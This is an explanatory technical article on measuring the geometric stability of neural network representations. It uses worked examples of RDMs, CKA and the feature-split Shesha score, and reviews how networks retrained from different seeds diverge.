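# Geometric stability of learned representations, and what it says about robustness and transfer

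## What stability of a representation's geometry means

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Inputs that the network has learned to treat as similar get similar lists. If we treat each list as a point in space, the pattern of distances between the points is the geometry of the representation. Geometric stability is how well that pattern survives a specified change, such as the loss of some of the numbers, noise in the photographs, or a second round of training. Researchers measure it partly in the hope that a network with a stable geometry will also cope with unfamiliar data and new tasks. That hope is hard to judge because "stability" refers to several quantities that need not agree.

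Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron in the layer. The columns are the feature coordinates. Everything below uses this definition.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has only four coordinates and receives three pictures.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
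|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The cosine distance between two rows is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. To get the cosine, we multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. For cat and dog, the products add up to 8. Each row here has length 3, so the distance is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Doing this for every pair gives a table of distances called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

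| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Dog | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Truck | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |

An RDM of this kind is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*), so only the entries above the diagonal carry information. There are three such entries for three inputs and about 50 million for 10,000 inputs. An RDM can also use other distances, such as Euclidean distance, which depends on the lengths of the rows as well as the angle between them.

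The sums of products, before any division, form the Gram matrix, which is XXᵀ for a representation X. In the example, its diagonal entries are all 9 and its off-diagonal entries are 8, 5 and 6. The Gram matrix determines the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, and therefore their distances. Multiplying X by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the coordinates, can change every number in X but preserves all of this geometry, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Much of the later argument depends on this property.

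### Comparing two geometries

Deleting the last two columns leaves the cat at (2, 1), the dog at (1, 2) and the truck at (0, 1). The cat and the dog are now 0.20 apart, the cat and the truck 0.55, and the dog and the truck 0.11, so the dog is now closer to the truck than to the cat.

Spearman correlation measures this by replacing the values in each list with their ranks and computing the ordinary correlation of the ranks, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. For the pairs cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck, the ranks changed from 1, 3, 2 to 2, 3, 1, so the correlation is 0.5.

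Comparing RDMs instead of activations is the core of representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it because nobody knows which recorded brain cell, if any, corresponds to which unit of a computer model. Two RDMs built from the same stimuli can be compared entry by entry without matching the underlying units, which *Representational geometry* calls the "representational dissimilarity trick". Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation for the comparison because there is seldom a good reason to expect the distances in one system to be a linear function of those in another.

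Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices. First subtract from each column its mean, so that every column averages zero. For two centered representations X and Y of the same inputs, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear form as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. X and Y may have different numbers of columns. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a useful reading of the formula: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating the coordinates nor multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes it.

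In the toy example, linear CKA between the representations before and after deleting the two columns is about 0.93, while the Spearman correlation is 0.5. CKA stays high because it gives most weight to large contrasts, and the contrast between cat and truck is still the largest. Spearman correlation falls with any change in the order of the distances, however small those distances are. Three inputs are far too few for either figure to mean much, but the gap shows that scores from different measures shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

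Principal components are perpendicular directions in the coordinate space. The first is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later one captures the most of the remaining variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA adds up the agreement between every component of X and every component of Y, weighting each pair by the variance of its two components. A few high-variance components can therefore largely determine the score. If a task depends on a low-variance component, losing that component will hardly change CKA.

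A later linear layer could undo any invertible linear remixing of the coordinates, not just a rotation, so a measure that ignores only rotations needs a justification. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations that have at least as many coordinates as inputs. They also trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and tested, for each layer, which layer of another network resembled it most. Linear CKA picked the matching layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the methods based on canonical correlation, which look for the weighted sums of columns that correlate best, 15.1% at most. This is good evidence that CKA ranks layers sensibly, but it doesn't show how similar two layers with a CKA of 0.8 are, since the right layer only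 had to score higher than the wrong ones.

Ignoring rotation isn't always right either. Klabunde and colleagues point to word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations leaves all distances unchanged, but the axes lose their meanings.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations, X and Y, remain after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. In its basic form it is sensitive to overall scale and to a shift of all the points, but centring and rescaling both matrices first removes these effects.

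### Measuring whether a representation is any use

None of these quantities is defined in terms of a task. To measure how well a representation supports a task, researchers commonly freeze the network and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the representation at one layer. Kornblith and colleagues did this at every layer of some very deep networks. In the deepest network, probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the layers, and the later layers had nearly the same representation as the last one, as measured by CKA.

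Transfer is the reuse of a representation on a task other than the one that produced it. LogME uses the frozen features and the new task's labels to estimate how well the representation will support that task. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses LogME as a proxy for probe accuracy across 170 pretrained vision models. Each score estimates fit to one labelled dataset, so a model can score high on one dataset and low on another.

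Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Accuracy on the shifted data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The standard benchmarks for small images are derived from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 10 and 100 categories. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. It also adds a spare type in each of four corruption categories, so some studies count 19. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are the original test sets with these corruptions applied. *AugMix* (2019), which introduced a training method for robustness, follows the usual rule that the training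 data must not include the test corruptions.

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) report that a standard network's accuracy fell from 95.3% on clean CIFAR-10 to 76.4% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity. Their geometric measures are based on graphs of neighbouring points.

Such a fall in accuracy can be measured by the total error on corrupted images or by how much corruption increases the error, and the two measures can disagree. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early deep network, with the later ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet photographs. Clean error dropped from 43.5% to 23.9%, and error on corrupted images dropped too. But when they subtracted each network's clean error, the improvement vanished and, if anything, the newer networks did slightly worse, so the better accuracy on corrupted images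 had come from better accuracy in general.

A measure of stability could owe its successes to the same cause, and partial correlation is the usual check. It is the correlation between two quantities that remains after a third has been accounted for. With a, b and c for the three quantities and r for the correlation of each pair, it equals

(r_ab − r_ac · r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²))

Suppose that stability and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.5 across a set of models, and that each correlates at 0.7 with clean accuracy. The partial correlation between stability and OOD accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is then 0.02, so stability adds almost nothing to what clean accuracy already predicts. Applying the same formula to ranks gives the partial Spearman correlation.

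### Four perturbations

A claim that a representation's geometry is stable means little unless the reader knows what changed. Most of the research covers four kinds of change, which differ in what is held fixed.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Some feature coordinates drop out | The network, its weights and the inputs | Distances computed from different sets of columns of one matrix |
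| The inputs | The network, its weights and the coordinates | The representation of the clean inputs and that of their altered copies |
| The random seed, in a fresh training run | The architecture, the training data, the training recipe and the test inputs | The same layer in two separately trained networks |
| The weights, through further training | The architecture, the starting weights and the test inputs | The same layer before and after the extra training |

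Dropping coordinates is the simplest test, since it needs no new data or training. Raju's estimator, Shesha, does this by averaging the agreement between random halves of the columns. The result depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating X preserves the full Gram matrix but generally changes a given subset of columns. A high score means that the geometry is spread redundantly over the coordinates, which matters to anyone who uses only part of a representation. It is less obvious why a high score should also mean that the network tolerates fog in its input images.

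When the inputs change, each altered image has a clean original, so rows can be paired. In the release notes *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) state that the first 10,000 images in each file are the test images at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same images at severity 5. With paired rows, we can ask how far each row has moved and, separately, whether the distances among the rows have changed. If a corruption shifts every row by the same amount in the same direction, all Euclidean distances among the rows stay the same, but cosine distances usually change because they depend on where the origin is.

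When two networks are trained from different seeds, neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other. Comparing their representations column by column, with one column per neuron, would therefore show disagreement even if the networks had learned the same thing in a different order. Researchers instead use CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance, all of which can ignore column order. These comparisons measure the training procedure as much as either network, because they test whether the same procedure produces the same geometry twice.

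Further training includes fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a narrower purpose. CKA can also compare a network with itself under different parameters, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes in its study of how networks lose old skills while learning new ones. Representational drift is the change in geometry between two such points in training. Drift is often intended, because learning something new should change a network's representations, so a low similarity score alone is not enough to distinguish learning from damage.

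### One representation or two

Similarity is a relation between two representations, while stability under the loss of coordinates is a property of one, measured by comparing a matrix with parts of itself. Either can be high when the other is low. Two networks may have nearly identical geometries even though removing half the columns destroys both. Or both networks may be highly redundant but differ in which pictures they represent as alike. Raju built synthetic representations with all four combinations of high and low similarity and stability, including cases with CKA above 0.97 and low agreement between halves.

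The distinction between similarity and stability is less clear for the other three perturbations. Researchers compute a similarity score between matrices from before and after a change, or from two training runs, and call it stability because of how the two matrices are related. This is fine as long as the reader knows which matrices were compared.

### The constant representation

A representation's geometry can be perfectly stable in the everyday sense and still be useless for classification. Suppose training goes badly and the network maps every input to the same row, say (1, 1, 1, 1). Blurring the photographs doesn't move any row, and deleting two columns leaves the rows identical to one another. If the collapse persists through further training, all the distances stay at zero. But a linear probe cannot tell a cat from a truck when their rows are identical, so with ten equally common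 categories it will be right 10% of the time.

When a representation maps every input to the same point, its stability score depends on the formula. A measure of how far the rows move gives a perfect score. Correlation measures are undefined because the distances are all tied, which makes the formula for Spearman correlation divide zero by zero. CKA is also undefined, because centering turns the matrix into zeros.

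That helps only when the collapse is exact. Suppose half of the coordinates in a wide layer always equal 1 and the other half all equal the picture's average brightness. Large random sets of these coordinates will put the pairs of pictures in almost the same order of distance, so the score, which measures agreement between the sets, will be well defined and close to 1. Yet a probe can learn only the picture's average brightness from this representation.

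A network's answers can also be stable without being useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich define perturbation robustness as the probability that a classifier gives the same answer before and after a small change to the input. A classifier that answers "truck" to every input scores 100%. Their definition of corruption robustness avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, which requires labels. Raju declines to treat stability as a universal measure of quality. For robust classification, Hazratian and Zia require that small changes to the input move the representation only a little relative to the boundaries between classes. A constant representation has no such boundaries because it maps every class to the same point.

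## Agreement between halves of the feature coordinates

Raju's estimator, Shesha, needs only a single representation X, without labels. It randomly splits the columns of X into two halves and measures how much the halves agree about which inputs are close together and which are far apart.

1. Shuffle the column numbers and cut the shuffled list in the middle. This gives two sets of columns, A and B, with none in common.
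2. Compute an RDM from the columns in A alone, using cosine distance, and a second RDM from the columns in B.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of each RDM, taking the pairs of inputs in the same order both times, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles until there are 30 correlations, and average them.

As a formula, feature-split stability is

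S(X) = (1/K) · Σ ρ(D(X_A), D(X_B))

where the sum runs over K random splits into A and B, X_A is the matrix with only the columns in A, D lists the distances above the diagonal, and ρ is Spearman correlation. Raju sets K to 30.

Like a single correlation, the score ranges from −1 to 1. When it is near 0, the order of the distances in one half does not predict their order in the other. When it is below 0, pairs that are close in one half tend to be far apart in the other.

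A layer of 512 coordinates can be halved in about 10¹⁵² ways, so 30 splits are a tiny sample. Raju therefore distinguishes the average over all equal splits, which the score is meant to capture, from the estimate based on 30 of them.

According to its source code, the Shesha package leaves one column out of each split when the number of columns is odd. It skips any split in which all the distances in one half are equal. It returns no score if there are fewer than four columns or if every split fails, as happens with a constant representation.

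### A worked example

One of Raju's examples, small enough to work by hand, uses two patterns over four inputs, u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1). The columns of X are 2u, v, 2u and v.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Input 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Input 4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

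There are only three ways to divide four columns into two pairs, so we can average over all of them instead of sampling.

Splitting columns 1 and 2 from columns 3 and 4 gives two identical halves, each with one copy of 2u and one of v. Their RDMs are the same, so the correlation is 1. Splitting columns 1 and 4 from columns 2 and 3 also gives 1, because each half has one copy of each pattern and the order of the columns doesn't affect the distances.

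The remaining split puts both copies of 2u in one half and both copies of v in the other. In the first half, inputs 1 and 2 have the row (2, 2) and inputs 3 and 4 have the row (−2, −2), so every cosine distance is either 0 (same direction) or 2 (opposite directions). The distances in the second half are also all 0 or 2, but different pairs of inputs have distance 0.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in the half with 2u | Distance in the half with v |
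|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |

Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, so in each list the two zeros get rank 1.5 and the four twos get rank 4.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so the deviations are −2 and +1. The products of the paired deviations sum to −6, and the squared deviations in each list sum to 12. The correlation is therefore −6/12, or −1/2.

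The score is the average of 1, 1 and −1/2, which is 1/2. The average alone does not show that the halves agree perfectly in two splits and disagree in the third. Shesha's documentation, *Core API*, describes an option that returns the score of every split, which would show this difference.

### The same points in other coordinates

Raju then rotates the coordinates, and the score falls from 1/2 to 1/6. One rotation with this effect mixes only columns 1 and 3. The new column 1 is 0.8 times the old column 1 plus 0.6 times the old column 3, and the new column 3 is 0.8 times the old column 3 minus 0.6 times the old column 1. The columns are now 2.8u, v, 0.4u and v. The distances between the full rows do not change, because 2.8² + 0.4² equals 2² + 2². But column 3 has shrunk from 2u to 0.4u, so a half that pairs it with a copy of v is now mostly v, while the other half is mostly u. The two splits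 that agreed perfectly drop to 1/2 each, the third stays at −1/2, and the average is 1/6.

Principal-component coordinates lower the score further. The first component is 2√2·u, the second is √2·v, and the rest have zero variance. Two columns allow only one split, which compares u with v, so the score is −1/2.

Rotation can also raise the score. If we rotate columns 1 and 2 by 45 degrees, each becomes a mixture of u and v. Every possible half then contains more of u than of v, so the halves rank the pairs in the same order and all three splits give a score of 1.

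| Columns | Feature-split stability | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2u, v, 2u, v | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2.8u, v, 0.4u, v | 1/6 | 1 |
| (2u + v)/√2, (v − 2u)/√2, 2u, v | 1 | 1 |
| 2√2·u, √2·v | −1/2 | 1 |

All four matrices have the same Gram matrix, so CKA does not distinguish them. They describe the same arrangement of four points, but the score ranges from −1/2 to 1 depending on the choice of axes.

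The effect doesn't depend on having only four inputs. In a larger demonstration, Raju shows a rotation that lowers the score from 0.903 to −0.008. To see how a score can fall this far, suppose that a representation carries 50 independent factors of equal strength, such as the size, colour and position of an object, and that each factor affects hundreds of coordinates. Any random half of the coordinates then contains information on every factor, so the halves agree. Rotating the axes so that each factor has its own coordinate preserves all the information, but a random split now divides the factors, with about 25 in each half. The distances in the two halves are then unrelated, and the score is close to 0.

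A single counterexample proves that rotation can change the score. Raju states explicitly that the theorem does not establish the direction of the change, so it does not show that rotations lower the score or that principal-component coordinates always do.

### What the score ignores

Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant α does not change the score. In every cosine distance, the dot product and the product of the two row lengths both gain a factor of α², which cancels. For the same reason, the score does not depend on the lengths of individual rows. Doubling the activations for only one photograph, for example, would not change any cosine distance.

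Reordering the columns has no effect either, if we average over all splits. Every split of the reordered matrix corresponds to exactly one split of the original with the same two RDMs, so the average is over the same correlations. A score computed from 30 random splits can still change slightly, because the same seed now selects different columns.

Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so transforming the distances does not change the score if their order is preserved. For example, the score is the same whether we use the cosine distance between two rows or the angle between them. Noise in the activations, however, can change the score because it can reorder the distances.

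Some routine preprocessing does affect the score. Subtracting the mean from each column moves the origin, and cosine distance depends on the origin. Rescaling a single column also changes the score. If one coordinate has values a hundred times larger than the rest, it will dominate the half that contains it, and the score will depend mostly on how well the other half matches that coordinate. Two laboratories that standardise their columns differently can therefore get different scores from the same network.

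### Checks on the estimator

To test whether the score responds to a known change, Raju built synthetic representations from signal and noise. The signal for 200 inputs came from 50 hidden factors spread at random over 256 coordinates, and the noise was independent in every coordinate. Raju varied the mixture over 21 values of a parameter α, from pure noise at 0 to pure signal at 1. The rank correlation between α and the score was 0.997.

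The mixture formula as printed cannot have produced this result. It scales the whole signal matrix to a length of 1 but leaves the noise unscaled, and noise of this kind in a 200-by-256 matrix has a length of about 226. Even at α = 0.95, the noise would be about 12 times as large as the signal, and the score would be near 0 at every level except the last. Presumably the code scales both. An earlier version of the paper also reported a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁶ for the correlation. No exact test on 21 points could give a p-value anywhere near that small, because 21 levels can be ordered in only about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways.

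Neither slip casts much doubt on the finding, because the design of the score nearly guarantees it. Noise that is independent in each coordinate is also independent between the halves, so more of it must lower their agreement. Noise shared by all coordinates could instead raise the score. For example, if a faulty camera added a random flicker that reached every unit of the network, both halves would register the same flicker.

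If two layers have the same mixture of signal and noise in each coordinate, the wider one will score higher, because a distance computed from more columns averages out more of the independent noise. The formula does not correct for width, which matters when comparing networks.

The number of inputs matters much less. Raju uses at most 1,600 throughout because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, from 79,800 pairs for 400 inputs to about 1.28 million for 1,600. He scored 15 pretrained vision models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both sample sizes, and the scores differed by 0.0115 on average over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. After averaging each model's change over the two datasets, which lets changes in opposite directions cancel, the differences ranged from 0.0002 for ResNet-50 to 0.0176 for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. All 15 models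 met the criterion of 0.05 that he had set in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, these models' scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.79, so an error of about 0.01 would seldom reorder models that are far apart.

To check reproducibility, Raju recomputed the CIFAR-10 scores of all 170 models in his main benchmark under three random seeds. The rank correlations between the seeds were at least 0.993. The standard deviation over the three runs was 0.75% of the mean for the median model and exceeded 5% for only five models. A large version of DINOv2, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels, ranked last each time, with scores of 0.291, 0.287 and 0.297.

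Raju attributes the remaining variation to the choice of column splits. But the LogME scores also changed with the seed, and LogME doesn't split columns, so the seed must have altered something else too, most likely which 5,000 images were sampled. If so, the check is stronger than he describes, because the rankings held when both the images and the splits changed, though it can't separate the two effects. He ran the other five datasets in the benchmark with one seed each and treats those scores as point estimates.

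These checks show that the procedure gives nearly the same number when repeated. A repeatable procedure can still measure the wrong thing, and whether feature-split stability is worth measuring depends on how it will be used.

### Splitting coordinates and splitting measurements

Neuroscientists also compare RDMs from separate parts of their data, such as different subjects or repeated measurements, but they do so to estimate the noise ceiling, the best match that any model could achieve. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of a brain area would not match the recorded RDM exactly. If the RDMs from different subjects or measurements correlate at about 0.5 with one another, a model that correlates at 0.45 with the data is doing very well.

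An early version of Raju's paper presented Shesha as an adaptation of this technique, but the current version stresses the differences. A noise ceiling is estimated by dividing the measurements and computing each RDM from all of the recorded features, whereas Shesha divides the features. Its score is not a ceiling on anything, including how similar two representations can be. In the worked example, matrices with scores of 1/2 and −1/2 had a CKA of 1.

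An ordinary trained network with its random elements switched off produces exactly the same activations each time it receives the same photograph. A comparison of repeated measurements, of the kind used for noise ceilings, would therefore score every such network at 1, whatever its feature-split stability. In a brain, feature-split stability can be high even when repeated measurements disagree. If a subject's alertness drifts during an experiment and affects all the recorded cells together, two halves of the cells may yield closely matching geometries that a second session does not reproduce.

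### Splitting the inputs

The first version of the paper also described an anchor-based variant and sample-split Shesha, which divides the rows instead of the columns. Two halves of the columns describe the same inputs, so both RDMs include a distance between the cat and the dog. But if the rows are divided into disjoint sets of inputs, the RDMs have no pairs in common to correlate. Raju now says that a sample split requires repeated observations of the same conditions, one set for each RDM. An anchor version would replace the full RDM with distances to a fixed set of reference inputs, and it would also need a rule for matching the other inputs. The current paper does not use or evaluate either variant.

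Both remain in the Shesha documentation, which describes the sample split as a measure of robustness to input variation. The sample-split function in the Shesha source code draws two random subsets of the inputs, computes the distances within each, and correlates the two lists position by position without matching the inputs, so the distance between a cat and a dog may be compared with that between a truck and a frog. The expected result is about 0 for any representation. The anchor function compares each anchor's distances to one set of inputs with its distances to a different set. Under the default setting, which ranks the distances separately for each anchor, the expected result is also about 0. A low score from either function is therefore not evidence that a representation is unstable.

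The package also has measures that use class labels, which concern how well a geometry fits a task and not whether its halves agree.

### Whether the coordinates are arbitrary

Feature-split stability depends on the choice of axes, which may be meaningless. Suppose a layer with activations X feeds a linear classifier with weights W, so that the outputs are XW. If we rotate the layer by an orthogonal matrix Q and apply the reverse rotation to the classifier, the outputs become XQQᵀW, which equals XW. The rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input, clean or corrupted, and therefore has the same accuracy on any dataset, but its feature-split stability can be very different.

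The score therefore cannot by itself cause a network to be robust or fragile on unfamiliar data. If it did predict OOD accuracy across trained networks, the reason would have to be how training happens to arrange information across the coordinates.

Raju grants that the "concern is real" but replies that the score is useful when the coordinates are themselves part of the analysis, as in selecting a subset of features, pruning, dropout (switching off random coordinates during training) and fitting probes to some of the units. He says that sensitivity to rotation is no advantage where only properties that survive rotation matter, and that scores need care when the coordinates of two models differ in meaning. The reply is persuasive. A neuroscientist whose electrodes reach 100 cells has measured 100 particular coordinates and cannot apply a rotation that mixes in the millions of cells the electrodes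 missed. The axes of the word representations that Klabunde and colleagues describe are not arbitrary either.

The score is most relevant when columns are selected at random, because it is an average over random selections. But it compares one half with the other half, while an analyst who discards half the columns usually wants to know how well the remainder matches the whole. In the worked example, keeping columns 2 and 4 leaves an RDM whose rank correlation with the full RDM is 0, keeping columns 1 and 3 gives 0.87, and each of the other four halves gives 1. The average is 0.81, well above the score of 1/2. An analyst who already knows which columns will be dropped can compare the remaining columns with the full set directly, and has little need for the score.

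The score fits pruning less well, because engineers seldom prune at random; they try to remove whatever contributes least. The example scored −1/2 in principal-component coordinates, the lowest value in the table, yet these coordinates make it easiest to see what to remove. Dropping the weaker column leaves a rank correlation of 0.87 with the full RDM. A low score indicates a risk from random cuts, but a representation with a low score can still tolerate well-chosen ones.

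Dropout removes coordinates at random, so it is closer to what the score measures, although it need not remove half of them. The direct evidence in Raju's paper comes from linear probes trained on random halves of the coordinates, not from dropout or pruning. A higher score went with steadier probe accuracy on five of six datasets after accounting for LogME, but LogME was the more consistent predictor. A probe can weight each coordinate to suit the task, whereas cosine distance does not reweight them. This may be why DINOv2 had the lowest average score of the 36 model families on CIFAR-10 but ranked fourth for the steadiness of its probes.

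## Stability when a network is retrained

A trained network's geometry depends partly on its random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. To find out how much the seed matters, researchers train the same architecture on the same data from several seeds, give every copy the same test inputs, and record the activations at each layer. The activations at layer 5 of two copies, for example, form two matrices whose rows correspond to the same inputs, and researchers compute a similarity score between them. Ten copies give 45 pairs for each layer, and researchers usually report the average score.

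Besides the initial weights, the seed may control the order of the training examples or which units dropout switches off. Some experiments vary only the initial weights and others vary every source of randomness, so "a different seed" can mean a smaller or a larger change.

### Aligning the neurons

Swapping neurons 12 and 40 in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged but swaps two columns of X. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalent orderings, and nothing in training makes it likely to produce the same one twice.

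Procrustes distance, CKA and comparisons of RDMs do not change when the units are reordered, but they also do not change under any other rotation. Most rotations would make some activations negative, which a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) cannot produce because it replaces negative values with zero. But a later linear layer could use the rotated activations just as well as the originals.

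Rotating a representation leaves its RDM unchanged only if the distance measure is unaffected by rotation. Correlation distance, the usual choice in neuroscience, subtracts from each image's activations their average over the units, and rotation changes that average. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, point out that a rotation about the origin can therefore alter correlation distances but not cosine distances. When they subtracted each unit's mean over all the images before computing the distances, their retrained networks looked slightly more alike. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes this centering.

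### How far the copies diverge

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The copies differed only in their initial weights and saw the training images in the same order. They classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. For each layer, the researchers computed an RDM from 1,000 test images, 100 per category. They defined representational consistency as the squared Pearson correlation between the RDMs of two copies.

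The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but consistency fell to 0.44 in the last, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. It fell to 0.71 in a second architecture, which had seven layers. Among ten copies of AlexNet, trained on the larger ImageNet photographs, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 0.62, and rose again to 0.84 in the penultimate layer.

Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on entirely separate images of the same categories. Changing the seed alone reduced consistency about as much as changing all the images. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) measured the share of a layer's variance that remains after removing what two networks have in common. The result was similar in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, where this share was 8.6% with new initial weights and 8.9% with new training data. In the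 last convolutional layer of the much deeper ResNet-34, it was 78% with new weights and 28% with new data, so the effect of the seed varies greatly between architectures.

The copies of All-CNN-C differed mostly in fine detail. When Mehrer and colleagues replaced the 100 images in each category with their average activation and compared the distances between categories, consistency in the last layer rose from 0.44 to 0.88. Averaging random groups of 100 images raised it less. The copies thus agreed more on how cats relate to trucks than on which cats are most alike. This makes sense because training penalises a network for confusing cats with trucks but does little to constrain how it arranges the cats.

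Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, reduced the differences between copies. At 60% dropout, last-layer consistency rose to 0.65, apparently because images clustered more tightly around category averages that were already similar across copies. At 80%, the averages themselves were less similar, and overall consistency fell again.

These differences are compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA almost always matches a layer with its counterpart in another copy, because the counterpart only has to score higher than the other layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same result for five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the later layers of the networks Mehrer and colleagues studied, however, different layers of one copy resembled each other more than a layer resembled its counterpart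 in another copy.

Mehrer and colleagues warned that if a neuroscientist compares a brain with a single trained network, a good match may be partly due to the seed. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) suggests that this risk can be small. It compared human brain scans with networks trained under several learning rules, using five seeds for each rule. In the early visual areas, the correlation between network and brain had a standard deviation over seeds of at most 0.006. By comparison, the untrained network's correlation with the primary visual cortex was 0.031 higher than that of the network trained by backpropagation, the standard method. In a later visual area, the choice of images caused much more uncertainty than the seed. But these results don't show that networks trained from different seeds had the same geometry. The correlations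 with the later area were all below 0.01, and two networks can each match a brain that weakly while having little in common.

### Agreement between copies and accuracy

If retrained copies agree because they have all found real regularities in the data, agreement might indicate good generalization. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested this by training five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Both groups reached almost zero training error, but the second could do so only by memorizing, since shuffled labels have nothing to do with what the pictures show.

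They compared the networks by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated pair of weighted column sums, one from each network, and then further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The distance is 1 minus a weighted average of these correlations, with more weight on sums that account for more of the layer's activity. Morcos and colleagues introduced this weighting because many of the correlations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that those correlations reflect noise.

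In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar to one another. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much closer to one another than the memorizing networks were, although the distances between them were still well above zero. The memorizing networks were no closer to one another than to the generalizing ones, even though they had memorized the same labels.

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at a range of widths. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate, and the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. They suggested that this distance, computed from training data, might predict test accuracy without held-out data. But width differed between the groups and could have increased both similarity and accuracy. The correlation would have to hold among networks of the same width to support their suggestion.

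Mehrer and colleagues found an almost equally strong relationship in the opposite direction. Their copies agreed most after the first pass through the training data and diverged as training continued. The correlation between consistency and test accuracy over the course of training was −0.91, and the obvious common cause is training time. The two experiments used different scores, but together they are a strong reason not to treat agreement between copies as a general sign of quality.

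Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks with the same architecture but different initial weights and learning rates. They grouped the networks by the CCA distances between their eighth layers and found five clusters. These almost exactly matched the clusters that earlier work had found by deleting more and more units and measuring how well each network still performed. This is evidence that geometry can reflect robustness to lost units. But because the learning rate also varied, the experiment does not show that geometric differences caused by the seed alone reflect robustness.

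### When a few inputs control the score

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare all the layers within very deep or very wide ResNets. They found long runs of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations, which they call block structure. It appeared every time they trained the large networks they examined, but the representations inside the block differed greatly between training runs. Corresponding layers outside the block were reasonably similar between training runs. Smaller networks also developed block structure when trained on less data, so it depends on the network's capacity relative to the size of its training set.

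Inside a block, each layer's first principal component explains most of its variance. As this share of the variance approaches 100%, the CKA between two layers approaches the squared cosine of the angle between their first components, where each component is a vector with one entry per input.

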